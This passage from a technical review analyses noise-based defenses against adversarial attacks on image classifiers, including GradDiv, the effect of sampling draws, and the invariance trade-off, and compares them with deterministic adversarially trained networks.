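GradDiv is also a training method. It adds a penalty to the loss when gradients from different noise draws point the same way. Lee and colleagues measure this agreement by scaling the gradient from each draw to length 1, which gives vectors v₁ to vₙ, and taking the length of their average:

ρ = ‖(1/n) · Σ vᵢ‖

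This "mean resultant length" is 1 if all the gradients share a direction and close to 0 if they cancel. It is tied to the mean cosine c between pairs of gradients by

ρ² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) · c

One version of the penalty uses an estimate based on ρ, another uses c, and a third uses the determinant of the matrix of pairwise cosines between the gradients. This determinant is 1 when all the gradients are perpendicular and 0 when two point in the same direction. Three draws per training image were enough.

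They prove that a step of size α in any direction raises the average loss by at most

α · M · ρ

plus terms of order α², where M is the length of the longest gradient. This bound is for changes measured by total distortion. If ρ is small, even an attacker who knows the exact average gradient gains little from a small step. But the bound describes one point, and the loss may rise faster elsewhere within the perturbation bound.

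For one MNIST image and 100 draws, GradDiv lowered ρ from 0.64 to 0.15. The formula above puts the mean cosine at 0.40 before and 0.013 after. An average of k such gradients has a cosine with the true mean direction of about

√( c / (c + (1 − c)/k) )

With 20 draws, this is 0.96 for the ordinary Adv-BNN and 0.45 with GradDiv. Reaching 0.96 with GradDiv would take about 1,000 draws on this image, about 50 times as many. A test that uses the same k for both networks therefore favors GradDiv.

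The CIFAR-10 results fit this. At ε = 0.03, GradDiv's lead over Adv-BNN was 6.8 points with five draws per step, 3.7 with ten and 0.4 with 20. GradDiv's accuracy fell by 4.3 points between ten and 20 draws and might have fallen further with more. The main comparison used ten draws, so its figure of 45.8% for GradDiv is probably too high.

On STL-10 the lead shrank less, from 8.8 to 7.3 points, and clean accuracy was also higher. On MNIST, the attack on the GradDiv network became weaker beyond 20 draws. A more accurate gradient should not weaken an attack, so the averaged gradient may be misleading. The attack's steps were also large, at a quarter of the bound.

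### Draws for the attack and draws for the prediction

*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* treats the attack and the prediction as using two separate sets of draws. Let m be the correct class's lead over a wrong class on the prediction draws, and g the gradient of that lead with respect to the image. If the class scores are linear in the image, a change δ fails to produce the wrong class exactly when

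m > ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos α

where α is the angle between δ and the direction that lowers the lead fastest. For example, with a lead of 0.5, a gradient of length 1 and a change of length 1, a perfectly aimed attack succeeds easily, but one that is more than 60 degrees off fails. A large margin, a short gradient and a wide angle all help the defender.

The condition predicted accuracy well for small changes, even though real networks aren't linear. The paper tested Bayesian and noisy-input networks on FashionMNIST and wide ResNets with dropout on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell as the attacker averaged more draws, because the angle narrowed.

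The number of prediction draws made little difference to robustness. Going from one draw to 100 changed accuracy under a one-step attack from 35.8% to 36.5% for a Bayesian network, and from 47.2% to 47.0% for a ResNet with a dropout rate of 0.6. The largest change was 3.3 points, in a network that also gained 6.6 points of clean accuracy. With more draws, the attack is better aligned with the gradient, but the gradient is shorter. If μ is the mean of g over noise draws, the expected loss of margin is

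E[−g · δ] = −μ · δ

however many draws the prediction averages.

The equation above counts against the paper's further conclusion that, because the angle never reaches zero, prediction noise leaves the defender an advantage that no number of attack draws can fully remove. An attacker who knows μ and moves directly against it lowers the expected lead by ‖μ‖ · ‖δ‖, exactly as in a deterministic network whose gradient is μ. The greater length of g offsets the remaining angle on average. The noise still makes some predictions right and others wrong by chance, but any lasting robustness has to come from the averaged network having a larger margin or a shorter gradient than the noise-free one.

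### Robustness and invariance to noise

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argue that a network trained to ignore noise loses the protection the noise provided. They call a classifier invariant if it gives the same label for every draw of the noise. They studied random processing of the input rather than noise inside the network, except for a retest of activation pruning.

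Their toy case is the one-number classifier described earlier, with inputs spread around +1 and −1. For an attack that moves the input by up to 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give:

| Classifier | Correct before the attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
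| Retrained on noisy inputs | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the benefit of noise appears and then fades as the classifier becomes invariant to it. The noise never improves robust accuracy, the usual measure, shown in the third column. It causes errors on inputs near the decision boundary, and the last column excludes these inputs because they were misclassified before the attack. This supports their view that the apparent robustness of such defenses comes from errors the noise introduces.

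They found the same trade-off in image classifiers on Imagenette. With up to six of BaRT's random transformations, fine-tuning on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90% and attack success to nearly 100%. When strong Gaussian noise was added to the image, targeted attacks almost never worked before fine-tuning but succeeded much more often afterward.

A retest broke activation pruning completely with 500 steps of PGD and one random draw per step. However, it used the code from the 2018 attack, and Dhillon and Carlini had found that this code implemented a weaker version of pruning than the original.

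### Whether the trade-off holds inside a network

The layers after a noise layer receive noisy activations, just as an ordinary classifier receives a noisy image. If training makes them insensitive to the noise, switching it off doesn't change the output, and the attacker faces a deterministic network. The same is true of weight noise that never affects the output.

The toy case also implies that the defense ends up no more robust than the undefended classifier, but this doesn't follow for noise inside a network. Retraining in the toy case only moves a threshold and leaves the input unchanged, whereas internal noise also changes what the earlier layers learn. With the noise removed, the network may therefore be more or less robust than one trained without noise. For parametric noise injection, it was less robust in six of seven cases.

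Gao and colleagues suggest that future defenses aim for a network that is invariant on clean images but not on adversarial ones. Results from Dziedzic and Krishnan give this idea some support. They found that the largest curvature of the network's output was about ten times as high at adversarial images as at the originals, so random noise often restored the right label. But as they moved the adversarial image further from the original, the range of noise strengths that restored the label shrank and then vanished. An attacker who aims well past the decision boundary can therefore remove much of this benefit.

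In randomized smoothing, invariance and robustness can increase together. With σ = 0.25, raising the share of noisy copies that receive the predicted label from 80% to 99% increases the certified radius from 0.21 to 0.58. Gao and colleagues make an exception for randomized smoothing when it is used to certify predictions. Noise in hidden layers could help in the same way, by making the averaged prediction smoother, and that benefit would remain even if an attacker averaged gradients.

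### The best deterministic networks as a scale

The gains from noise in these studies are mostly over weak networks. The sampling paper also tested noise on a strong one, an adversarially trained wide ResNet with 69.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, by making the last layer's weights random without retraining the rest. Accuracy under attack fell from 48.0% with one attack draw to 45.0% with five and 43.9% with ten. The paper doesn't report a test with the noise off, which would have needed no extra training.

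On CIFAR-10, adversarial training without test-time noise has improved by far more than any randomized defense claimed to add to it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a very large network on synthetic images and reached about 74% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, with about 94% clean accuracy. That 74% is about 31 points above Adv-BNN's 43.0% in Lee and colleagues' comparison, while Adv-BNN's lead over its own baseline was 7.5 points. Newer networks may do better than 74%.
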